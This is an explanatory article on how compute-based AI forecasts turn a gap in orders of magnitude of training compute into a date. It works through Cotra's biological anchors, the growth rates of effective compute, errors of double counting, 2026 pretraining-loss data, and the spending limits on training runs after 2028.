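# Converting orders of magnitude of required compute into calendar years

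## What a compute requirement is and how a date is read from it

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) uses the amount of computation available for training to estimate when a system with a stated ability will become possible. Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, or parameters, as it processes large quantities of data. The forecaster estimates how much computation the training would take, then projects the date when that much will be available to developers.

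The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of hardware. A cluster of chips with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, running for 100 days at a third of that speed, performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on an early forecast of this kind. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 models above that level in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Because the numbers are large, forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A thousandfold increase is three OOMs and a doubling is about 0.3. Successive increases can be added in OOMs instead of multiplied,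 and going from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP is an increase of 12 OOMs.

Developers also learn to do more with each FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this algorithmic progress in image recognition and found that a 2019 program needed about 44 times fewer FLOP to match what AlexNet, an image classifier, achieved in 2012. Forecasters combine better algorithms and bigger computers in one measure, effective compute, which Davidson (2023) defined in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* as software multiplied by physical compute. In his example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

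A compute requirement is the amount of training compute that a forecaster assumes is enough to reach a particular AI milestone with the algorithms of a particular year. The gap is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the largest training runs at the time and that requirement.

### The two halves of a forecast

The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an effect on the world at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra separately estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms and in which year a developer could afford that much.

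Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not measure the requirement directly. She took guides, or "anchors", from biology and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The centres in this table follow a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's.

| Anchor | Guide to the requirement | Centre (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
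| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like computing power, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-like computing power, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-like computing power, feedback over weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
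| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors and used the same calculation for each. She multiplied the FLOP that a model performs per subjective second, the length of the "effective horizon" in subjective seconds, and the number of horizons that training takes. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. She put the FLOP per subjective second at around 10^16, one OOM above her central estimate for the human brain. The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether a small change to a model's parameters has made it better or worse. The number of horizons grows as the model's parameter count to the power of about 0.8.

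The compute requirement is proportional to horizon length, so a horizon a thousand times longer adds three OOMs. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

She also assigned almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest published runs in 2020, and discounted those between 10^23 and 10^27. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already.

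The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements together hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor holds the next 30%. The middle of the distribution therefore lies near the medium-horizon centre, at about 10^34.5 FLOP. The round figure of 10^35 that later writers give for Cotra's forecast is half an OOM higher.

The other half of the forecast, the compute available, depends on the price of a FLOP, the money a developer will spend on one run, and algorithmic progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes algorithmic progress as how much better a FLOP in some later year is than a FLOP in 2020. The three factors multiply, so their growth rates in OOMs per year add. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years (0.12 OOMs a year), that spending would double every two years after 2025 (0.15), and that better algorithms would halve the requirement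 every two to three years (about 0.12). The sum is 0.39 OOMs a year, or growth of roughly 2.5 times a year.

Later forecasters kept this structure but changed parts of it. Epoch AI's interactive model uses the same three growth factors but takes the requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its training compute. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model use Cotra's method of estimating the requirement, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and add the effect of AI systems that automate AI research.

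The resulting date is the year in which some developer could afford the training run. Transformative AI (TAI) could arrive later, because of regulation or a lack of data, or earlier, if there is a cheaper route than one enormous run. Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of TAI in the near term, where unforeseen bottlenecks matter most, and understated it in the long term, when researchers would have had time to find other routes.

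Some critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole scheme. Yudkowsky expected a paradigm change that no multiplier on compute could represent, much as no amount of extra effort would have produced an aeroplane before people knew how to build one. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that no such change had come by 2026 and that effective compute had tracked progress reasonably well. This record covers only six years of scaling, so it is weaker evidence about the many OOMs that may remain.

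### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

Suppose that effective compute grows by the same factor *m* every year. After *t* years it has grown by *m* multiplied by itself *t* times, and it meets the requirement when that product equals 10 raised to the size of the gap. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

**years = gap / log10(annual growth factor)**

The denominator is the growth rate *g*, in OOMs per year, so each additional factor of ten takes 1/*g* years.

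| Annual growth factor | OOMs per year (*g*) | Years per OOM | Years for 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 1.08 | 0.93 | 11 |
| 3.6x | 0.56 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.8 | 82 |

The last column is close to Cotra's problem. The largest runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^35 leaves a gap of 12 OOMs. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 2.5 times a year, developers reach the requirement in about 30 years, in 2050. If it grows 12 times a year, they reach it in about 11 years, in 2031. Early forecasters assumed roughly the lower rate, but later measurements were close to the higher one.

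Cotra's full model gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The simple division gives a similar date partly by luck. She expected compute to grow faster than the constant rate used in the division until 2025, and more slowly once spending neared a ceiling, and these two differences have opposite effects on the date.

At a given growth rate, an error in the compute requirement shifts the date by a fixed number of years per OOM. If the long-horizon anchor rather than the medium-horizon anchor is right, the requirement rises by 2.5 OOMs, which adds about six years at 2.5x growth and a little over two at 12x. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait, so going from 2.5x to 12x removes 19 of the 30 years.

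Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and, by her own account, least on algorithmic progress. Her requirement distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, while her three growth forecasts are single best guesses. The main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* is that the final spread of dates therefore leaves out uncertainty about the growth rates. The formula supports this objection, because with a gap of 12 OOMs, even a modest error in *g* moves the date by several years.

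The division also works when growth varies, as long as *g* is the average over the whole period. Davidson used it to estimate how long developers would take to get from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. He put that distance at 4 OOMs. In his simplest model, growth starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and later falls to about 0.4, averaging near 0.5. Dividing 4 by 0.5 gives eight years.

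### Stating a gap so that it has one size

A phrase such as "eight orders of magnitude to go" has a definite meaning only once the forecaster specifies the milestone, the kind of compute and which year's algorithms are assumed.

The compute requirement can vary greatly with the choice of milestone. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can perform practically all of them, requires 10^36. People might call either one "AI that transforms the economy", but the 4 OOMs between them take ten years to cross at 2.5x growth per year and nearly four at 12x. Cotra's 10^35 is for a third milestone, so its difference from Davidson's 10^36 does not show that the two disagreed about how hard AI is to build.

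It matters whether a compute figure refers to one training run, one developer or the whole world. A run uses only part of a developer's hardware, because the developer needs the rest for experiments, smaller models and paying customers, and each developer owns only part of the world's hardware. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's AI computing going to the largest run could still rise by 3 to 4 OOMs. A forecaster who compares the requirement for one run with the world's total capacity therefore underestimates the gap by 3 to 4 OOMs. If compute grows 2.5x a year, the forecast date will be seven to ten years too early.

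The growth rate has to describe the same quantity as the gap. Compute in the largest training run can grow faster than world computing capacity only while the run's share of that capacity is rising. Davidson expected that by 2030 this share would have only 1 or 2 orders of magnitude left to rise. Requirements in the biological-anchors tradition refer to a single run, so the gap should be measured from the largest single run.

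The algorithm year is the easiest of these conditions to overlook, and writers often quote a requirement without it. In Davidson's work, "with 2020 algorithms" means that experts in 2020 could have trained the system if they had suddenly received the compute and then had two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Training the same system takes fewer FLOP with the algorithms of a later year. Cotra expected her own distribution to shift towards lower amounts as algorithms improved, perhaps even below 10^23 FLOP.

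### Counting algorithmic progress once

A forecaster can count algorithmic progress either as a reduction in the physical compute that a system requires or, "equivalently" in Davidson's words, as an increase in the effective compute that developers have. Doing both counts the same progress twice.

For the same 12-OOM gap, suppose for illustration that physical compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, for combined growth of 12x a year.

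| Requirement | Compute available | Years to cross | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10^35 | Effective, growing 12x a year | 11 | 2031 |
| Falls threefold a year | Physical, growing 4x a year | 11 | 2031 |
| Falls threefold a year | Effective, growing 12x a year | 8 | 2028 |
| Stays at 10^35 | Physical, growing 4x a year | 20 | 2040 |

The third and fourth rows each contain a mistake that readers can't detect from the final date alone. The third has the double count, which brings the date forward by more than three years. The fourth leaves out algorithmic progress, which delays the date by nearly nine.

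Double counting is most tempting when someone updates an old forecast. In 2023, with the same growth rates, the largest run would use about 10^24.8 physical FLOP, or 10^26.2 FLOP in 2020 terms. The requirement would be 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms and about 10^33.6 in 2023 terms. The gap is 8.8 OOMs in either 2023 terms (33.6 − 24.8) or 2020 terms (35 − 26.2). Subtracting 26.2 from 33.6 mixes the two baselines and counts three years of algorithmic progress twice, which gives a gap of 7.4 OOMs, 1.4 too small.

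### Restating requirements to a common year

The same adjustment makes forecasts from different years comparable. To carry a requirement forward, divide it by the algorithmic gains of the years in between. In OOMs:

**later requirement = earlier requirement − years × log10(annual algorithmic gain)**

In 2023 the forecaster Matthew Barnett centred his distribution for transformative AI on about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. Cotra's figure of 10^35 assumes 2020 algorithms, so it has to be adjusted before the two are compared. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, three years of progress amount to a factor of 27, or 1.4 OOMs, which lowers her figure to about 10^33.6. The two centres then differ by 1.6 OOMs, a factor of about 40 instead of a thousand. At 12x growth per year, that gap takes roughly a year and a half to cross.

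Barnett's explanation of his number shows how easily physical and effective FLOP can be confused. A commenter had counted about 2 OOMs of physical FLOP between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Barnett replied that the step was plausibly closer to 3 OOMs in effective FLOP, so his requirement, 7 OOMs beyond GPT-4, was only about 2.3 more steps of that size. Dividing the same 7 OOMs by the physical step would give 3.5 steps.

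The restated difference depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If the requirement halves about every two and a half years, as Cotra more slowly assumes, three years of progress lower it by less than 0.4 OOMs, and the two centres stay about 2.6 OOMs apart. Keeping the threefold rate but starting from 10^34.5, which is nearer the actual middle of Cotra's distribution, brings them within 1.1 OOMs of each other. All of these differences are smaller than the standard deviation that Barnett put on his own estimate.

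## Measuring how fast effective compute is growing now

Forecasters have put the growth of effective compute at anything from 2.5x to 12x a year, and they reach these totals by estimating the parts. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of four quantities: the money spent on its cluster of chips, the computing speed that a dollar buys, the time the run lasts, and the efficiency of the algorithms. If these grow by factors of *s*, *p*, *t* and *a* each year, their growth rates in OOMs add:

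**g = log10(s) + log10(p) + log10(t) + log10(a)**

Epoch AI's measurements give roughly these current values:

| Multiplier | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster (*s*) | 1.86x | 0.27 |
| Compute per dollar (*p*) | 1.35x | 0.13 |
| Length of the run (*t*) | 1.4x | 0.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (*a*) | 3x | 0.48 |
| All four | about 10.5x | about 1.0 |

Epoch AI finds that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.6x a year. This figure already includes the lengthening of runs, because a run that lasts 40% longer costs about 40% more on the same cluster. Multiplying it by 1.4 would count the extra time twice. Dividing 2.6 by 1.4 leaves growth of about 1.86x a year in the cost of the cluster itself.

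The first three multipliers give growth in physical compute of 3.5x a year, while Epoch AI's direct count of the FLOP in training runs gives 4x to 5x. Much of the difference may come from compute per dollar, where growth estimates range from 35% to 60% a year depending on the years compared. As another check, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5x a year, which matches the product of spending growth and compute-per-dollar growth in the table. The comparison is loose because the table describes leading developers and the chip figure describes the whole market, but it makes a large error in the estimate of physical compute growth less likely.

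### How the early models came out too slow

Cotra and Davidson forecast these multipliers before most of the evidence existed. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and found that effective compute was growing about 12x a year, while the model's settings implied about 2.5x. The blogger Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* but gave the figures as 10.7x and 3.6x, and attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress.

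In both accounts, algorithms improve 3x a year, compared with the 1.3x that the early models assumed. The accounts differ on physical compute, mainly on how fast the early models assumed it would grow. Crox used the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which world output grows 3% a year, the share of output spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of that computing used for AI training grows 55%. Together these give growth of 1.9x a year. Alexander's 3.6x, divided by 1.3x for algorithms, leaves 2.8x. Cotra's long-run assumptions about spending and prices also give only 1.9x, so the 2.8x probably reflects the fast growth in spending that she expected up to 2025.

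| | Assumed | Measured | Shortfall (OOMs per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, both accounts | 1.3x | 3x | 0.36 |
| Physical compute, Crox | 1.9x | 4x | 0.32 |
| Physical compute, Alexander | 2.8x | 3.6x | 0.11 |

Algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall on Crox's figures and about three quarters on Alexander's. The measured totals are much closer, at 12x a year (1.08 OOMs) and 10.7x a year (1.03 OOMs), a difference that changes the time to cross a gap by about 5%.

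The accounts also differ on how the correction changed the date. Alexander wrote that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves artificial general intelligence to 2030. But Crox had both raised the growth rate and lowered the compute requirement for full automation of the economy, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP in 2022 terms. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he measured Davidson's remaining distance to full automation from that level.

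| | Requirement of 10^36 | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth rate | about 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth rate | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone therefore brings the date forward by five or six years. Simple division gives a similar answer. Going from 10^27 at the end of 2024 to 10^36 is 9 OOMs, which would take a little over eight years at 12x a year and end in 2033. Crox then built a set of scenarios by hand, with growth slowing over time and the lower requirement in the central case, and their mean is the date of about 2030. Keeping Davidson's original requirement and correcting only the growth rate would put the date in the mid-2030s.

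Cotra based her figure for algorithms on Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement per year. She slowed this to about 1.3x because, she reasoned, researchers could not optimise directly for a transformative model that did not yet exist, as they could for a narrow benchmark. She also thought such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once. Her adjustment explains 0.1 OOMs of the annual shortfall in algorithms. The other 0.25 OOMs, the gap between 1.7x and 3x, comes from the choice of task. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the measured speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

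### How well anyone knows the algorithmic rate

The figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, each on one of two standard collections of text. It fitted a scaling law with an added term for time, to separate gains due to larger models from gains due to better methods. The compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year.

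This estimate is very uncertain. The preprint gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, equivalent to growth between 1.8x and 5.3x a year. In the published version, Ho and colleagues widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, even though they lowered the confidence level to 90%. With the wider interval, the algorithmic contribution could be anywhere from 1.5x to 64x a year, or 0.16 to 1.8 OOMs a year.

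In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a publicly released training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44x over six years, or 1.9x (0.27 OOMs) a year.

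This is probably too low for the frontier. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help more at larger scales. Public recipes also leave out improvements that the leading companies keep secret. The experiments do show that "algorithmic efficiency" includes much that is not an algorithm in the ordinary sense. For example, a developer can raise effective compute by filtering its training text better, without changing the model's design.

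Prices are easy to look up, but they are an imperfect substitute for measuring effective compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, assembled a large dataset of the cost of running models on benchmarks. That cost can fall because chips get cheaper or because models get smaller, so a forecaster who adds the whole decline to growth in physical compute will count cheaper hardware twice.

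### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Run length has the clearest limit of the four multipliers. Epoch AI expects the longest training runs, growing at 1.4x a year, to reach about nine months around 2027 and then stop lengthening.

The limit exists because a developer that must fix its chips and algorithms when a run begins gets more training time by starting earlier, but worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate *r*, a run of length *T* ending on a fixed date yields effective compute proportional to *T* × e^(−*rT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*. With compute per dollar growing 1.35x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year, *r* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, between eight and nine months. If the developer's budget for chips also grows 1.86x a year, the best length drops to about six months. The best length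 is longer for a developer that can adopt new chips and methods during a run.

Once runs stop lengthening, growth falls by 0.15 OOMs a year, from about 10.5x to 7.5x. Crossing 5 OOMs then takes 5.7 years instead of 4.9. The date of the change is less certain than its size. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. If those estimates are current, runs will reach nine months in almost three years at the present trend. That leaves a gain of only about 2.6x, or 0.4 OOMs, so a forecaster who assumes runs keep lengthening for a decade overestimates effective compute by more than an OOM.

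Spending cannot outrun the economy forever either, though its limits lie further off. Nothing comparable forces algorithmic progress to stop on a known date.

### How much physical compute the 2026 models used

A December 2026 disclosure complicates the estimate of physical compute growth. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these models included some that had advanced the frontier of capability.

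Crox put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years of growth at 3.5x a year would bring the largest runs to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times McCandlish's ceiling. The disclosure covers most of one company's models, so larger runs may exist elsewhere. But if 10^26 FLOP was enough to train a leading model in 2026, physical compute at the capability frontier had grown by no more than 1.5x a year since GPT-4. For effective compute to have kept growing by 1 OOM a year, better data and algorithms must have contributed more than 0.8 OOM a year.

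This suggests that a forecaster may know the total growth rate of effective compute better than the separate contributions of physical compute and algorithms. If training runs grew more slowly than the trend while capabilities kept improving, the estimate for algorithms has to rise by about as much as the estimate for physical compute falls.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Another way to measure growth is to start from how good the models became, without using the four multipliers. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over all tokens.

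Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released them for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Fitting two joined straight lines to the data shows loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

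A scaling law turns such a fall into effective compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic regularity: as compute rises, loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Many versions add a floor *E*, because some of any text is unpredictable however much compute a developer uses. With the algorithms held fixed,

**L = E + k × C^(−α)**

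where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and *k* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If loss falls from *L*₁ to *L*₂, solving for compute gives

**OOMs gained = (1/α) × log10[(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E)]**

The answer is in units of effective compute because it is the extra compute the old algorithms would have needed to reach the new loss. It is the same whether the developer reached that loss with a bigger run, better data or better algorithms.

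The constants depend on the kind of model and the test text, so a forecaster can't safely reuse constants from another experiment. The table below starts from a loss of 0.90, about the level of OpenAI's 2024 models, and applies three illustrative sets of constants to one year of each trend.

| Exponent (*α*) | Floor (*E*) | OOMs per year before the break | OOMs per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
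| 0.05 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.15 |

In every row, the new rate is about eight or nine times the old one. This is slightly more than the ratio of the slopes because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The absolute rates vary much more across rows. The old rate is far below 1 OOM a year in all three, while the new one could be anywhere from the usual rate to twice that. A sevenfold break at OpenAI is therefore compatible with OpenAI having fallen behind the industry's normal pace and now returned to it.

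### A lasting acceleration or a recovery

The history of OpenAI's models supports the idea of a recovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, and the later GPT-5.5 roughly matched it. Part of the recent fall in loss therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached by using more compute.

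gw regards this as the explanation to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that date is close to the break in METR's fit. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements to computing capacity that had gone on growing in the meantime. On this account the steep part of the curve contains several years of progress, and it should flatten once the company has used up the backlog.

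If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. From late 2022 to late 2026, the loss falls by 0.022 a year for a little over three years and then by 0.156 a year for nine months. The total drop is about 0.19, or 0.047 a year, which converts to between 0.2 and 0.6 OOMs a year using the constants in the table.

Data from a second company could distinguish a recovery at OpenAI from a change across the industry. Within two weeks, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes are comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than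 at OpenAI. They thought this difference might come partly from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

This is consistent with a recovery at OpenAI, perhaps combined with some general acceleration. We can't dismiss general acceleration, because 机器之心 reports that the loss of Anthropic's unreleased November model dropped sharply, and AI systems may now be speeding up research at both companies. Still, the evidence for a faster rate comes from only a few models over less than a year.

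Some of the break may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI's numbers may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made by 2024 and make the early trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

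### Why other measures show no break in 2026

If effective compute had begun to grow seven or eight times as fast, other measures of ability should show some sign of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own capability index each combine results from many tests, and neither shows a break in trend in early 2026.

On 5 December Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. A model's test results depend both on how well it predicts a single token and on how effectively it uses many tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss measures only the first ability, while both indices allow models to write at length. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of many tokens up to 2025 and more from pretraining since, so that overall capability kept growing at a steady rate. METR presents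 this as a hypothesis in a research note, which has had less review than its reports.

Several of OpenAI's models fit the hypothesis well. The values below come from oaoage's account of Kaplan's article, and the capability scores use Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
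| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward successful attempts at a task. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o or the reasoning models o1 and o3, but it scored below both reasoning models. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with hardly any change in loss.

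A growth rate based on loss will therefore miss part of the progress that matters to a forecast. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of that part for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The proportion may differ at the leading companies, which do not release their parameters.

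The capability indices sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration in three of four measures. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives each model at most five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

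Here too the timing differed between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models had a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but someone who took both accelerations as industry-wide would have multiplied them and expected progress at four times the original rate. The same mistake is possible with the loss data, because a break in one company's curve can occur when it adopts methods that others already use.

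### Choosing a rate and a range

About 1 OOM a year is a reasonable central rate for the next two or three years. It is the sum of the four multipliers in OOMs, and Crox's and Alexander's totals are both close to it. The rate drops to about 0.9 OOMs a year when run length reaches its limit.

The same parts give a range of 0.67 to 1.38 OOMs a year. At the low end, physical compute grows only as fast as chip sales (0.40 OOMs), and data and algorithms improve at the rate Patel and Han measured (0.27). At the high end, physical compute grows 4.6x a year (0.66), and algorithms improve at the top of the preprint's interval (0.72). Either extreme requires two errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the deviations from the central rate combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which narrows the range to about 0.8 to 1.3.

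The number of years equals the compute gap divided by the growth rate, so symmetric uncertainty about the rate extends the late side of a forecast more than the early side. A gap of 5 OOMs takes five years at the central rate, 3.6 years at 1.4 OOMs a year, and 7.1 years at about 0.7.

The growth rate should also be measured over a period about as long as the forecast. Nine months of steep improvement are informative about next year but much less so about 2035. The loss data are best handled by assigning some probability to a temporary burst and leaving the central rate unchanged. If effective compute grew by 1.65 OOMs for one year, as in the middle row of the scaling-law table, and then returned to 1 OOM a year, the burst would add 0.65 OOMs and bring every later date forward by about eight months. If the faster rate lasted, a gap of 5 OOMs would close in three years.

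## Projecting growth past 2030

Effective compute may keep growing by about 1 OOM a year until near the end of the decade, but closing a large gap between current and required compute would take until well into the 2030s. Physical compute accounts for a little over half of the current growth, and much of that comes from rising budgets. A developer that doubled the cost of its largest cluster every year, starting from $25 billion in 2026, would pay $25 trillion for the cluster of 2036, which is most of a year's output of the US economy. Growth in spending has to fall towards the growth rate of the economy long before then, after which physical compute would grow mostly because each dollar buys more of it.

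According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5x a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Growth in costs and in performance per dollar multiplies to 5.2x a year, which accounts for the whole increase in compute. If costs stopped rising, training compute would grow by 0.17 OOMs a year instead of 0.7, and the next OOM would take nearly six years instead of less than a year and a half. The lower figures behind the central estimate of 1 OOM a year imply a similar minimum growth rate.

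### When the bill becomes too large

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov worked out when this would happen by listing the largest training systems at two-year intervals and extending the series.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7 × 10^18 | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
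| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

Speed rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year, and cost rises 2.35x a year from 2024 to 2026. At that pace, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion and the 2030 system $770 billion. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible, but thought $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, funding would stop growing after the 2028 system, and compute would grow only as fast as compute per dollar improves, about 1.4x a year.

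From 2022 to 2028, training systems become about 2,000 times as fast, a gain of 3.3 OOMs in six years, or one OOM every 1.8 years. If growth after that is 1.4x a year (0.15 OOMs), each OOM takes 6.8 years, and gaining another 3.3 OOMs takes 22 years, until about 2050.

The cost trend is based on only two systems. Epoch AI finds slower growth of 1.9x a year in the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers since 2019. At that rate, a cost of $25 billion in 2026 grows to $140 billion late in 2028 and $770 billion in 2031, so the slower trend delays the problem by only about a year.

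Nesov's projected 2028 system looks harder to build on time. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, which is more than he expected for that year. His 2028 system would need the equivalent of 15 million. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that the capacity of the largest single site grows about 2.2x a year. A developer could still keep to Nesov's schedule by training one model across several sites.

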